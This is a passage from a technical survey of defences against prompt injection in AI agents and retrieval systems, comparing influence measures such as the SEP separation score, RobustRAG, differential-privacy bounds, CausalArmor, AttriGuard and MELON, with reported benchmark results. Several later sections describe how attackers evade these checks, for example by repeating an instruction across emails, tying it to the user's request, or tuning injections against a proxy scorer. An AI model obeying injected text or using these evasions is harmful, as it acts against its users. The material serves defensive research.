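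The maximum log-ratio takes the worst outcome instead of the average. Research on differential privacy, which limits what a system reveals about any one record, uses this quantity with natural logarithms:

max |ln [ P(o) / Q(o) ]| = ln (0.1/0.01) ≈ 2.30

The three distances can disagree about which change is worse:

| Chance of approval, without and with the sentence | Total variation | KL divergence (bits) | Maximum log-ratio |
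|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 2.30 |
| 45% and 54% | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 0% and 0.1% | 0.001 | infinite | infinite |

Total variation treats the first two changes alike, while the other distances give more weight to an action that has become ten times as likely. In the last row, KL divergence and the maximum log-ratio are again only yes-or-no tests, because any increase from a probability of exactly 0 makes them infinite.

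For the original invoice assistant, which makes no other mistakes, the total variation distance is r, the probability that it obeys the injected sentence. The distance therefore ranks partial injections correctly, as long as only that sentence changes. If the invoice amount can change too, the distance reaches its maximum of 1 even for the honest assistant, as channel capacity did.

### The separation score

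Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, use distance the other way round, so that a large value is good. They take a probe, which is a short instruction unrelated to the task, and compare the model's output when the probe is among its instructions with its output when the probe is in the data. For a task s, data d and probe x, the separation score of a model g is

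sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

where D is a distance such as KL divergence, the plus sign joins two pieces of text, and E averages over tasks, data and probes. A model that merely glued its instructions and data together would behave the same in both cases and score 0. A model that obeys probes only among its instructions should score highly.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly for free text, so the practical version looks for a single word. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the probe is "Tell me what a group of crows is called." A model that answers the probe will almost certainly write "murder", and a model that only judges the sentiment almost certainly won't. Zverev and colleagues call such a word a witness, and they calculate two figures from it:

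- Utility is the share of probes whose witness appears when the probe is among the instructions.
- Empirical separation is the share of those same probes whose witness does not appear when the probe is in the data.

If a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they appear in its instructions, and 60 of those 80 when they appear in the data, its utility is 80% and its separation is 20/80 = 25%.

Zverev and colleagues' dataset, SEP (short for "Should it be Executed or Processed?"), has 9,160 combinations of task, data, probe and witness. They wrote 30 tasks and 100 probes by hand, then used GPT-4 to expand the tasks into 300 subtasks with matching data. The probes vary in how insistently they are worded, and each is placed at random at the beginning or end of the surrounding text.

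The nine models tested had separation scores from 13.3% to 73.2% without any special measures. The table gives some of the results. Its last column, calculated from the other two figures, is the share of all probes that the model answered in both positions.

| Model | Separation | Utility | Answered in both positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 13.3% | 84.8% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 83.3% | 66% |
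| GPT-4, best prompt | 95.3% | 96.6% | 5% |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% | 36.7% | 10% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3% | 83.3% | 46% |
| Llama-2 (7B), fine-tuned | 93.3% | 16.5% | 1% |

A model can get a high separation score even if it rarely follows instructions at all. After fine-tuning, Llama-2 answered only about one probe in six even when the probe was a proper instruction, and its 93.3% separation score was calculated only from those probes. Across the seven open models, fine-tuning raised average separation from 37.5% to 95.5% but lowered average utility from 67.8% to 50%. GPT-4 did well on both once its prompt explained which text was data, although Zverev and colleagues caution that it may have had an advantage because it helped create the dataset. Within a model family, the larger or newer model usually had worse separation. Zverev and colleagues suggest this is because more capable models can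 more easily do the task and answer the probe in the same reply.

Later papers have used the test in other settings. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes separating instructions from data in a model's architecture, uses the separation score as its main measure. *CommandSans* (2025) puts 992 SEP samples into simulated tool results, which are closer to what an agent reads. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) applies SEP to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and counts every response containing the witness as a successful injection. According to *SecOPD* (2026), such matching can overestimate success, because the witness may occur inside a longer word or the model may quote the probe without following it. *SecOPD* therefore uses matching only to find candidates, which another language model then checks.

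The witness test can also miss an effect completely. If a model refuses every task whose data contains a probe, the witness never appears and the model scores perfect separation, yet anyone can stop it working by adding one sentence to an email. Comparing its output with and without the probe would give a total variation distance of 1. *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) addresses part of this problem by requiring that a model not only ignore the probe's instructions but also keep instruction-like text that the task needs as data. A translator, for example, should translate the question about crows along with everything else.

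### Answering from each document separately

Tests like SEP can't rule out attacks that nobody tried, so some researchers look for proofs. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a model's vulnerability is at most one minus its robustness. The bound assumes that a harmful output always differs from the model's normal output, so harmful outputs can't be more common than changed ones. But the proof covers only small changes to the input, and the paper states that it doesn't apply to prompt injection, where the attacker can add whole sentences.

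A different kind of proof assumes that the attacker controls a limited number of documents but can write anything in them. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for relevant passages and gives them to a model along with the user's question. Its defence, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers.

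For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Suppose there are ten passages and the attacker controls one. If the other nine give five votes to the leading answer and three to the runner-up, the attacker can raise the runner-up only to four, so the malicious passage cannot change the result. If the nine split five to four, the attacker can force a tie, so there is no guarantee. When the guarantee holds, the system satisfies exact noninterference for the attacker's passage, even though its answer depends on the passages as a group.

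Voting works poorly for free text, because "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" would count as different answers. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps those that enough answers share. The model then writes a final answer from the keywords without seeing any passage. With the default settings for short questions, a keyword must appear in at least two answers if all ten passages produce an answer. An attacker who controls one passage can't introduce a new keyword, but can repeat a keyword that only one honest answer contains, so that it is kept. To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues run the model on every set of keywords the attacker could cause and record the worst result.

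The other version, for longer text, combines the passages one token at a time. The model predicts the next token from each passage separately, and RobustRAG adds up the probabilities. A single passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, so changing one passage can't overturn the top token's lead if that lead is large enough. If the lead is too small, the system can use the token the model predicts without any passages.

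These are the results for Llama-2 (7B) with ten passages, one of them malicious. The first row uses voting and the others use keywords. The guaranteed figure is a lower bound that holds against every possible malicious passage.

| Task | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers, RealtimeQA | 61% | 64% | 34% |
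| Short answers, Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

RobustRAG reduced ordinary accuracy slightly on questions and more on biographies. In timing tests with another model, it took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. The guarantee covers well under half of the short-answer questions, but actual attacks did much less damage than the worst case allows. On RealtimeQA, a prompt injection in one passage succeeded 97% of the time against ordinary RAG and 12% of the time against the keyword version, which still answered 64% of questions correctly.

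The guarantee weakens as the attacker controls more passages, and it disappeared in tests when the attacker controlled five of the ten. It also covers only questions that a single passage can answer. Xiang and colleagues leave questions that combine facts from several passages to future work, and they didn't test agents that call tools.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the repeated model calls by combining passages before the model reads them. It turns each small group of passages into an embedding, a list of numbers representing meaning. It then looks for the tightest cluster containing more than half the groups and gives the model a weighted average of the passages in the group at the cluster's centre. The proof requires most groups to be free of malicious passages. If two of ten passages are malicious, pairs meet this requirement because 28 of the 45 possible pairs are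 clean, but groups of three don't because only 56 of the 120 possible groups are.

PRA-RAG reached 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate on MS MARCO, a set of search questions, when a fifth of the retrieved passages were poisoned. However, Tan and colleagues focus more on false information than on prompt injection, and their theorem limits only how far the combined embedding can move, so a small movement could still change the model's answer from "approve" to "reject". *RAGSentinel* (2026) also looks for a geometric consensus among documents and passes the model a context it treats as trusted.

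### Limiting how far one document can move the output

Differential privacy allows every document some influence and puts a limit on it. A randomised system M satisfies it if, for any two neighbouring inputs D and D′ and any set of outputs S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In *Private-RAG* (2025), for example, two collections are neighbours if one contains a single document that the other lacks. When δ is 0, ε bounds the maximum log-ratio. A positive δ allows a small additional difference in probability. *Private-RAG* uses the condition to protect sensitive documents, but the same inequality limits what an attacker can achieve by adding one document.

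*DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) enforces a related limit while a model writes. Someone first marks the sensitive parts of the context. For each new token, the model calculates one distribution with a marked part visible and another with all marked parts hidden. DP-Fusion mixes the two, using as much of the first as the limit allows, and samples the token from the mixture. With several groups of marked text, it makes one prediction per group plus one without any of them. Thareja and colleagues designed it for paraphrasing private documents, and mention that the limit also mitigates injections that resemble jailbreaks. To use it against injections, a developer would mark the untrusted email.

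DP-Fusion limits Rényi divergence. With the settings Thareja and colleagues use, this is the logarithm of an average probability ratio, so a given limit allows larger changes than the same limit on the maximum log-ratio. Suppose a payment has a probability of 0.1% without an email, and an injection in the email would make it certain. A Rényi limit of 1 lets DP-Fusion mix in about 4% of the hijacked distribution, which raises the payment's probability to as much as 4.2%. Thareja and colleagues also quote a rule for converting a Rényi limit into ordinary differential privacy. With their settings, including δ = 0.001, the rule adds 6.9 to ε, which multiplies the allowed probability ratio by about 1,000. The converted guarantee would therefore allow the payment's probability to rise from 0.1% to 100%.

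Even the stricter maximum log-ratio is hard to set at a useful level. With δ = 0, these are the highest probabilities it allows for an action that normally has a probability of 0.1%:

| Bound on the log-ratio (ε) | Multiplier (e^ε) | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 5 | 148 | 14.8% |

A bound of 1 gives real protection, since an attacker could expect about one payment in 370 attempts, compared with about one in seven with a bound of 5.

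But the bound also limits legitimate influence. Suppose the user asks the assistant to book whatever meeting time an email proposes, and without the email the assistant would pick that time with probability 0.1%. After the assistant reads the email, that probability can be at most 0.27% with a bound of 1, or 15% with a bound of 5. Raising it to 90% requires a bound of at least ln 900 ≈ 6.8, which would also let an injection raise the probability of the payment to 90%. A limit on each token or step also gives a weaker guarantee for a whole task, because the permitted changes accumulate.

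A developer could set a strict bound for payments and a loose one for text. This seems workable when the user's request already determines whether to pay, because the model can then do the task without any document making a payment much more likely. It wouldn't work for tasks such as approving invoices, where the decision to pay depends on the documents.

Certified aggregation has the same difficulty when only one document contains the answer. If nine of ten passages are irrelevant, the model replies "I don't know" to each of them, and RobustRAG excludes those replies from the count, so the tenth passage can determine the answer alone. But if one of the nine is malicious and produces an answer, two answers remain and the keyword threshold falls to 0.4. A single mention is then enough for the attacker's keywords to reach the final prompt alongside the correct ones. Xiang and colleagues accept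 this as a basic limit, because their method can guarantee a correct answer only when useful passages outnumber malicious ones.

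## Estimating influence by removing text and tracing its effect

Once an agent has proposed an action, a defender can test whether it would have done so without a particular passage, which is a narrower question than how much influence a document could have. This counterfactual test requires at least one extra run of a model with the passage removed, replaced or weakened. The auditing tool of Cai and colleagues runs it on text the tool has already flagged as suspicious. Other methods turn the result into a score or use it to decide whether to allow a tool call.

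### The leave-one-out score

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, score each piece of an agent's context by leaving it out. Let Y be the tool call the agent proposes, C the whole context, and X one piece of it, such as the user's request or an email. The leave-one-out attribution of X is

Δ_X(Y) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

Suppose the assistant approves an over-limit invoice 90% of the time with the sentence "approve this" and 1% of the time without it. The sentence's score for approval is ln(0.9/0.01) ≈ 4.5, or about 6.5 bits. A score of 0 means removing the text does not change the action's probability, and a negative score means the text made the action less likely.

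The formula has the same form as single-run contamination, log₂ [Pr(o | u, t) / Pr(o | t)], except that the denominator is the output's probability given the context without the text, instead of its average probability over everything the attacker might have written.

The leave-one-out score does not depend on how common attacks are. If half of all over-limit invoices contain the sentence, the assistant approves 45.5% of over-limit invoices overall, and approving one that contains the sentence gives log₂ (0.9/0.455) = 0.98 bits of contamination. If every over-limit invoice contains the sentence, contamination is 0. The leave-one-out score is 6.5 bits in both cases, and calculating it doesn't require considering all the other emails an attacker could have sent.

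A leave-one-out score has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as the action becomes less likely without the passage. A passage that raises an action's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand scores 13.8 with natural logarithms, about three times as much as the sentence that gets most invoices approved. Contamination in one run, by contrast, can't exceed −log₂ of the probability that the attacker would send that text, because the average always includes the text itself.

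### Comparing the user's support with a document's

A high score for an email could just mean that the agent needed it. CausalArmor therefore compares the email's score with that of the user's request. Kim and colleagues expect the request to provide most of the support for an ordinary privileged action, and the email to provide most of it when an injection succeeds.

CausalArmor does nothing until the agent proposes a privileged action with untrusted text in its context. A smaller model then calculates the probability of the proposed call with the full context, without the user's request, and without each tool result in turn. These calculations don't depend on one another, so they can run as one batch. CausalArmor divides each score by the number of tokens in the call, |Y|, to get a normalised score Δ̄, and flags an untrusted passage S if

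Δ̄_S > Δ̄_U − τ

where U is the user's request and τ is an adjustable margin. At τ = 0, it flags any passage that supports the action more than the user does. Raising τ flags more passages.

Suppose a payment call is 30 tokens long. Removing the user's request lowers the call's log-probability by 3, and removing an email lowers it by 30. The normalised scores are 0.1 and 1, so CausalArmor flags the email. Kim and colleagues introduced the normalisation to make the margin comparable across calls of different lengths. At their default of τ = 0, the normalisation can't affect the result because it divides both scores by the same number.

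Another language model then rewrites each flagged passage, keeping the relevant facts and removing any instructions. CausalArmor also blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the first flagged passage and asks the agent to choose again.

Blanking out the agent's reasoning matters because an injection can still affect the agent after its text is removed. In one example, a landlord's notice contains a genuine rent increase and a false message saying that the agent must make a transfer to see the full file. The agent notes in its reasoning that it has to make the transfer. If CausalArmor cleans only the notice, the agent still follows its own note and sends the money. Without blanking out the reasoning, average attack success rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. The example also shows a weakness in the score, because deleting a passage doesn't remove what the agent has already concluded from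 it.

Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on AgentDojo with three attack templates, including two that they had a model write after it had seen failed attacks. These are their own results, with attack success averaged over the templates:

| Agent's model | Tasks completed without attack, undefended | Tasks completed without attack, CausalArmor | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CausalArmor | Relative running time without attack |
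|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.6% | 56.3% | 17.2% | 0.5% | 1.30 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89.4% | 82.5% | 8.2% | 0.2% | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8% | 86.6% | 6.5% | 0.1% | 1.22 |

The two stronger models lost six or seven percentage points of ordinary performance, which is more than the description of utility as "preserved" suggests. The rewriting also accounts for much of the low attack success. PromptArmor, a defence that has a model clean external text without attribution, let through similarly few attacks (0.3% or less on average), but it completed fewer ordinary tasks (41% to 77%) and took about twice as long. So the attribution score seems to help mainly by deciding when cleaning is worth doing.

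DoomArena is a harder test in which another language model reads the conversation between a customer and a shopping agent and rewrites the product catalogue to fit it. Attacks on an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 88.9% of the time without a defence and 3.7% of the time with CausalArmor. Ordinary performance fell from 73.6% to 71.0%. The attacker adapted to the conversation but didn't try to lower its attribution score.

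Kim and colleagues also prove a bound. In a task of T steps with m malicious tools available, the probability of any malicious privileged action is at most

T · m · e^−(β + γ)

β is how strongly the agent prefers the right action once the suspect text is gone, measured as a gap in log-probability, and γ is how much the cleaned text adds to that preference. With ten steps and five tools, the bound is 0.2% if β + γ = 10, but if β + γ = 3 it is above 100% and guarantees nothing. The proof assumes that β and γ are positive at every step, which amounts to assuming that the cleaning worked. The experiments indirectly support this assumption but don't measure either quantity for every malicious action.

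### Weakening the text instead of deleting it

Deleting an invoice deletes the amount as well as the injected sentence. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, try to keep the information and remove only its force as an instruction. Their ideal measure, the control effect of external text on a tool call c, is

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

where p(c) is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the original text, and p₀(c) is the probability when the same text still provides facts but no longer steers the agent. This is the leave-one-out formula with a weakened context in place of a shortened one. They also define the overall steering power of the text as the KL divergence between the two distributions over tool calls.

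Nobody can construct the ideal weakened text, and commercial models often don't reveal the probabilities, so AttriGuard runs a substitute test. It works in five steps:

1. The agent reads the original text and proposes a tool call.
2. A second model rewrites the external text. It turns structured data such as code into ordinary sentences, and turns "You should send the report" into "The text states that the report should be sent."
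3. The agent chooses its next step again, with the rewritten text but with the same record of its own earlier actions.
4. AttriGuard checks whether the original call survives. The second run must call the same tool. If the arguments match, the call survives, and if they differ, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task.
5. A surviving call goes ahead. Otherwise the agent gets an empty result and a warning to concentrate on the user's task.

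Keeping the earlier actions fixed prevents small, harmless differences from building up until the two runs have little in common. A stronger setting also weakens reasons. For example, it changes "Payment to A is required to complete this task" to a claim that payment to A is relevant.

In tests by He et al. with GPT-4.1-mini, the simpler design of giving the agent only the rewritten text lowered ordinary task completion from 70.6% to 61.8%, because rewriting can damage details that the agent needs for its tool calls. Weaker rewriting, which changed only the structure and did not shift the text to the third person, let 12.2% of attacks through, while the default setting let none through.

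The survival test gives only a pass or fail, while the control effect was meant to measure the degree of influence. In a single comparison, a call that would appear in 40% of weakened runs can fail just like one that would appear in none. A developer could estimate the control effect by repeating both the original and weakened runs. A call that appeared in 90 of 100 original runs and 1 of 100 weakened ones would have an estimated effect of 4.5, but this one decision would require 200 runs.

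### Hiding the user's task

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang et al., 2025) removes the user's request instead of the untrusted text. The reasoning is that when an injection takes over, the agent's next action depends mostly on the injected text and hardly at all on what the user asked. If so, the agent should act much the same when it can't see the user's request.

MELON runs the agent twice at each step, once normally and once with a neutral prompt in place of the user's task. The second run still receives all the tool results so far. If those results contain no instructions, the second run should call no tools. If they contain an instruction to send money, it will probably try to do so, and MELON stores that call. MELON then turns each tool call into an embedding and raises an alarm if a call in the ordinary run is close enough to any stored call. Storing the calls matters because the second run has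 no user task to finish, so it may reach the attacker's task several steps before the ordinary run does.

MELON raises an alarm only when both runs make matching calls, because the ordinary run may ignore the injection even when the second run follows it. For the invoice assistant, "approve this" may well lead both runs to approve an over-limit invoice, while an honest invoice should lead only the ordinary run to approve. But if an invoice within the limit contains "approve this", both runs may also approve it, and MELON would then block a correct payment.

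Zhu and colleagues report that MELON combined with an extra defensive prompt lowered attack success on AgentDojo to 0.32% with GPT-4o, while the agent completed 68.7% of tasks. The developers of the other two methods also tested MELON for comparison. In Kim and colleagues' tests with Claude 4 Sonnet, about 0.1% of attacks succeeded against MELON, but the agent completed about 42% of tasks under attack, half as many as with no defence.

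The next table gives He and colleagues' results on AgentDojo. They left out 62 of 944 attack cases because either the attacker wanted only to change text or the user had told the agent to follow any instructions in a document. The fixed attacks use four standard templates. For the adaptive attacks, an automated attacker was told which defence was in place and had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases.

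| Agent and defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attacks succeeding | Adaptive attacks succeeding | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, none | 57.6% | 16.9% | not reported | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MELON | 54.4% | 0.3% | 82.0% | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AttriGuard | 67.4% | 0% | 6.6% | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, none | 59.8% | 15.5% | not reported | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MELON | 54.4% | 10.5% | not reported | 29.5 |
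| Llama 3.3 70B, AttriGuard | 54.4% | 0% | 9.8% | 41.2 |

MELON stopped nearly all fixed attacks on Gemini but did much worse against an attacker who adapted. AttriGuard did much better against adaptive attacks, but took nearly three times as long to run as an undefended agent. The adaptive results come from few cases (6.6% is 4 of 61), and He and colleagues designed both the defence and the version of the attack used against it. AttriGuard also blocked more legitimate calls in long tasks. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, which can need up to 18 tool calls, the Llama agent's ordinary performance fell by about 20%.

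### Tracing a reply back to its sources

After an attack, an investigator can use the same counterfactual idea to find which of hundreds of passages may have caused a bad reply, but removing passages one at a time would take a model run for each.

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) removes a random selection of sentences from the context and calculates how probable the original reply is without them. After a few dozen trials, it fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the reply based on which sentences were present. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, and each remaining weight estimates how much one sentence contributed. The method assumes that contributions are roughly additive, which is often reasonable for facts in a summary but less so for instructions that work only in combination.

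TracLLM instead divides the passages into groups, scores each group, discards the weaker ones, splits each remaining group in half, and repeats until it reaches single passages. If it starts with 1,000 passages in ten groups of 100 and keeps the best five groups each time, it reaches single passages after eight rounds and 80 group scores, compared with 1,000 scores for testing each passage separately. It may discard a group early because the one malicious passage in it has little effect while its neighbours are present.

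AttnTrace avoids most of these runs by using the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. It averages only the largest weights in each passage, because averaging all of them could hide a short instruction in a long passage, and it repeats this on random subsets of the passages. TracLLM can take hundreds of seconds to trace one reply, and the AttnTrace paper reports that its method is both faster and more accurate. But a passage can receive strong attention without affecting the reply, so a careful investigator would still remove the suspect passage and check whether the reply changes.

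### Passing on only the labels that mattered

Influence estimates might also reduce label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes passing labels through a language model as an open problem. One direction it proposes is graded labels that record how much information an output carries about each labelled input.

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) keeps ordinary labels but passes on only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. Suppose an assistant has ten documents, one of them untrusted, and three of the trusted ones are enough to produce an equally good answer. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the system finds those three documents and has the model write the answer again using only them, so the new answer doesn't need the untrusted label.

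This is safer than relying on a score because the model writes the answer again without reading the untrusted document, so it can't copy from the document or obey it. An estimate that the document had little influence could be wrong. The untrusted document may still influence the new answer indirectly, by affecting which documents are chosen. There are 1,024 ways to choose from ten documents, so in principle the choice could carry up to 10 bits of influence. This could matter if the system picks whichever documents best reproduce a first answer that the attacker had already distorted.

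Siddiqui and colleagues built one version that puts retrieved documents in the prompt and another that uses a k-nearest-neighbours language model, which adjusts its predictions using similar stored examples. They compared their approach with a baseline in which the model itself predicts the right label. They report that in an agent setting, their method gave a more permissive label than the baseline in more than 85% of cases. This figure measures how much freedom the system gained, and only on tasks that didn't need the untrusted text. An invoice assistant can't answer without the invoice, so its output would keep the untrusted label.

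### Changing the model's internal state

All these methods change the text and observe how the output changes. With an open model, researchers can instead change the activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test whether a signal researchers can read inside a model also controls what the model does.

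They first trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether a command was an instruction or data. The same words, such as "Calculate 24 plus 76", appeared after "Execute this request" in some prompts and after "Summarize this note" in others, with and without quotation marks. When they reversed the link between quotation marks and role for the test, the classifier still ranked a random instruction above a random piece of data 92% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A classifier given only features such as length and punctuation did no better than chance.

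They then tried activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. One prompt asked for the weather and the other for a calculation. In Qwen-2.5-7B, copying the last token's activations had little effect up to layer 14 but switched the choice of tool every time from layer 18. Copying only the component along the direction that separates instructions from data switched 82% to 98% of choices at layers 18 to 22, but none at layers 8 to 16, although the classifier could already identify the role at those layers. Copying everything except that component switched only 4% to 7% of choices.

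Both prompts were genuine requests from a user, so they differed in the tool they needed but not in their role. A direction that switches between them must therefore carry something besides role, and this result doesn't establish that the model's sense of what counts as an instruction controls its choice of tool. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test shows sensitivity to this direction, but not how an unaltered model uses it.

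Their experiments on AgentDojo bear more directly on injection. For these they calculated a new direction from the difference between runs in which the agent had obeyed an injection and runs in which it had resisted, then reduced the activations along that direction in other runs. These are the results for 96 attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B at layer 20:

| Where they changed the activations | Attack success |
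|---|---|
| Nowhere | 84.4% |
| Last token before the action | 31.3% |
| Tokens of the injected text | 28.1% |
| A random token | 83.3% |

So the effect depended on the injected text and the moment of decision, and the agent still completed 95.8% of ordinary tasks. However, the effect didn't generalise well. On a separate set of 240 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, a direction calculated from Slack runs lowered attack success from 34.6% to 21.2%, while the original instruction-or-data direction left it almost unchanged. A direction learned from tool outputs lowered the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but had little effect on attacks through Slack or the agent's stored memory. The fixed direction didn't reduce the success of adaptive attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, which was 26.3% before and 27.4% after.

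These results give reason to doubt any influence measure that relies only on reading a model's internal state, because the distinction between instruction and data was easy to read in layers where changing it had almost no effect on the action.

### How the estimates fail

Leave-one-out attribution gives the wrong answer when passages duplicate or depend on each other. Suppose two emails are involved in an attack that raises the probability of a payment from 1% to 90%. The scores depend on how the emails work together:

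| How the attack works | First email removed | Second email removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either email is enough | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Both emails are needed | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

In the top row, an attacker sends the same instruction in two emails, and both score 0, which makes them look harmless. CausalArmor's rule would miss them at τ = 0 if the user's request also scores 0, because neither email scores higher than the request. A slightly positive margin would catch both emails but would also flag more innocent documents.

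Testing groups of passages would solve this, but ten passages have 1,023 possible groups. ContextCite's random removals help because they sometimes drop both emails at once. If it tried all four combinations of keeping and dropping the two emails equally often, and fitted the weights without a penalty, each email would get a weight of about 3.4. The attacker can respond by adding more copies of the instruction. If each trial drops each email independently with probability ½, six copies will all be removed in an average of one trial out of 64. In 32 trials, there is only a 40% chance of this happening at least once, and if it never happens, the instruction seems to have no effect.

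Kim and colleagues discuss a different trick, splitting an instruction across several passages. They argue that one passage usually has to trigger the action and so keeps a high score, and that in natural language it is hard to spread influence thinly enough to escape detection. Their argument seems reasonable for split instructions, but it doesn't cover repeated ones. They leave tests on groups of passages to future work.

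An attacker can also raise the user's score. Suppose the attacker writes in an email that the payment should go to a new account if the user has asked for a change to the rent. The agent makes this payment only when both the email and the user's request are present, so removing either lowers the payment's probability from 90% to 1%. The email and the request both score 4.5, and CausalArmor doesn't flag a tie at τ = 0. MELON would probably miss this email too, because it hides the user's task, which makes the condition false.

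Removing text can also create a context that the model would not normally see. If a tool result disappears, the agent may call the tool again, which lowers the probability of a payment whether or not the result contained an instruction. Zhu and colleagues encountered this problem when building MELON. Given only tool outputs, the model treated them as examples to imitate and made arbitrary tool calls, so the researchers added a neutral prompt and sample conversations.

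*GIF* (2026) keeps the passage but slightly changes the numbers that represent it inside the model, then measures how far the output distribution shifts. This shows how sensitive the model is to small changes in the passage, which isn't the same as the effect of removing it. If an injection has made a payment almost certain, a small change to the injection may leave the payment almost certain, so the injection could get a low score even though it was decisive.

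The scores may also come from a model other than the agent itself. Commercial services often don't provide the probabilities that leave-one-out attribution needs, so CausalArmor gets them from a smaller proxy model, by default Gemma 3 12B. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which attribution scores from models differing tenfold in size had a correlation of 0.94. In their tests with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, proxies above 8 billion parameters identified most attacks, and those above 12 billion came close to stopping all of them. They judged the proxies by how many attacks got through because the agent's own scores weren't available for comparison. A good average correlation also gives limited assurance against an attacker who looks for cases where the two models' scores differ. Kim and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the proxy could tune an injection against it, and they recommend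 keeping its identity secret or changing it regularly.

The automated attacker in He and colleagues' tests targeted the defence directly. Some of its injections included a statement that the request must not be modified or sanitised during processing, to stop the second model from weakening them. None of these worked. The successful attacks all had the same goal of getting the agent to visit a particular website. In these, the attacker removed all the commands and left a hint that more detailed information was available there. AttriGuard therefore had no command to weaken, and the agent proposed the visit in both runs because looking up more information was a plausible part of the user's task.

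## Why legitimate dependence on documents defeats raw measures

An agent's action can depend heavily on a tool result and still be what the user wanted. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent can't make the transfer without getting the number from a banking tool. But this dependence doesn't give the tool authority over who receives the money, because the user has already chosen Alice.

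Contamination, channel capacity, distances between distributions and leave-one-out scores measure influence (what shaped an action) but not authority (who was entitled to shape it), so an authorised case and an unauthorised one can get the same score.

Suppose the agent makes the transfer to Alice 90% of the time after looking up her account number. Without the tool result, it would still attempt a transfer 45% of the time, but it would have to guess her eight-digit account number. The leave-one-out score of the tool result is ln(0.9 ÷ (0.45 × 10⁻⁸)) ≈ 19.1. Suppose an attacker then adds a line to the result telling the agent to use Mallory's account instead, and the agent obeys 90% of the time. The score for the transfer to Mallory is also 19.1, so any threshold would either flag both transfers or allow both.

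The invoice assistant has the same problem. The total variation distance is 1 both when the amount changes an honest assistant's verdict and when "approve this" changes an obedient assistant's verdict, but the user wanted only the amount to affect the verdict.

Weighting by harm would distinguish a payment to Alice from a payment to Mallory, but only because whoever writes the gain function already knows that the user chose Alice. If the user had asked to pay Mallory, the payment to Mallory would need a different weight.

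### The same action with a different source

The untrusted text, the action and its authorisation often change together when a benchmark compares an attack with a harmless run. Any of these changes could explain a higher score. Ahad and colleagues designed an audit to separate these explanations.

Legitimate dependence occurs in ordinary benchmark tasks. In an initial check of 29 privileged decisions from 25 harmless tasks, the user's request had more influence than the tool results in 75% of cases where the request contained the needed value, but in only 17% of cases where the agent had to look the value up.

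Ahad and colleagues then built 24 matched cases, six for each of four actions: sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a Slack workspace and adding a participant to a calendar event. In one version of each case, the user's request contains a value that the action needs, such as an account number. In the other, a legitimate tool returns the same value. The action, its intended effect and the user's permission are the same in both versions. They also scored an unauthorised version of each action, such as a transfer to Mallory. They supplied this action to the scoring model themselves instead of waiting for an agent to propose it.

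The score follows CausalArmor's comparison of the user's support for an action with the support from untrusted text. It is the difference between the two, so a lower score looks more like an attack. These are the results with Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B as scoring models:

| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Average change when the value moves from user to tool | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Cases in which this move looks more like an attack | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
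| Average difference between unauthorised and authorised actions | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Cases in which the unauthorised action looks more like an attack | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Cases in which the harmless move changes the score more | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

With Llama, moving the value lowered the user's support by 0.43 on average and raised the tool's support by 0.75. The moved value accounted for 99.7% of the total change with Llama and 96.4% with Gemma. The score therefore followed the value to its new source, as an influence measure should.

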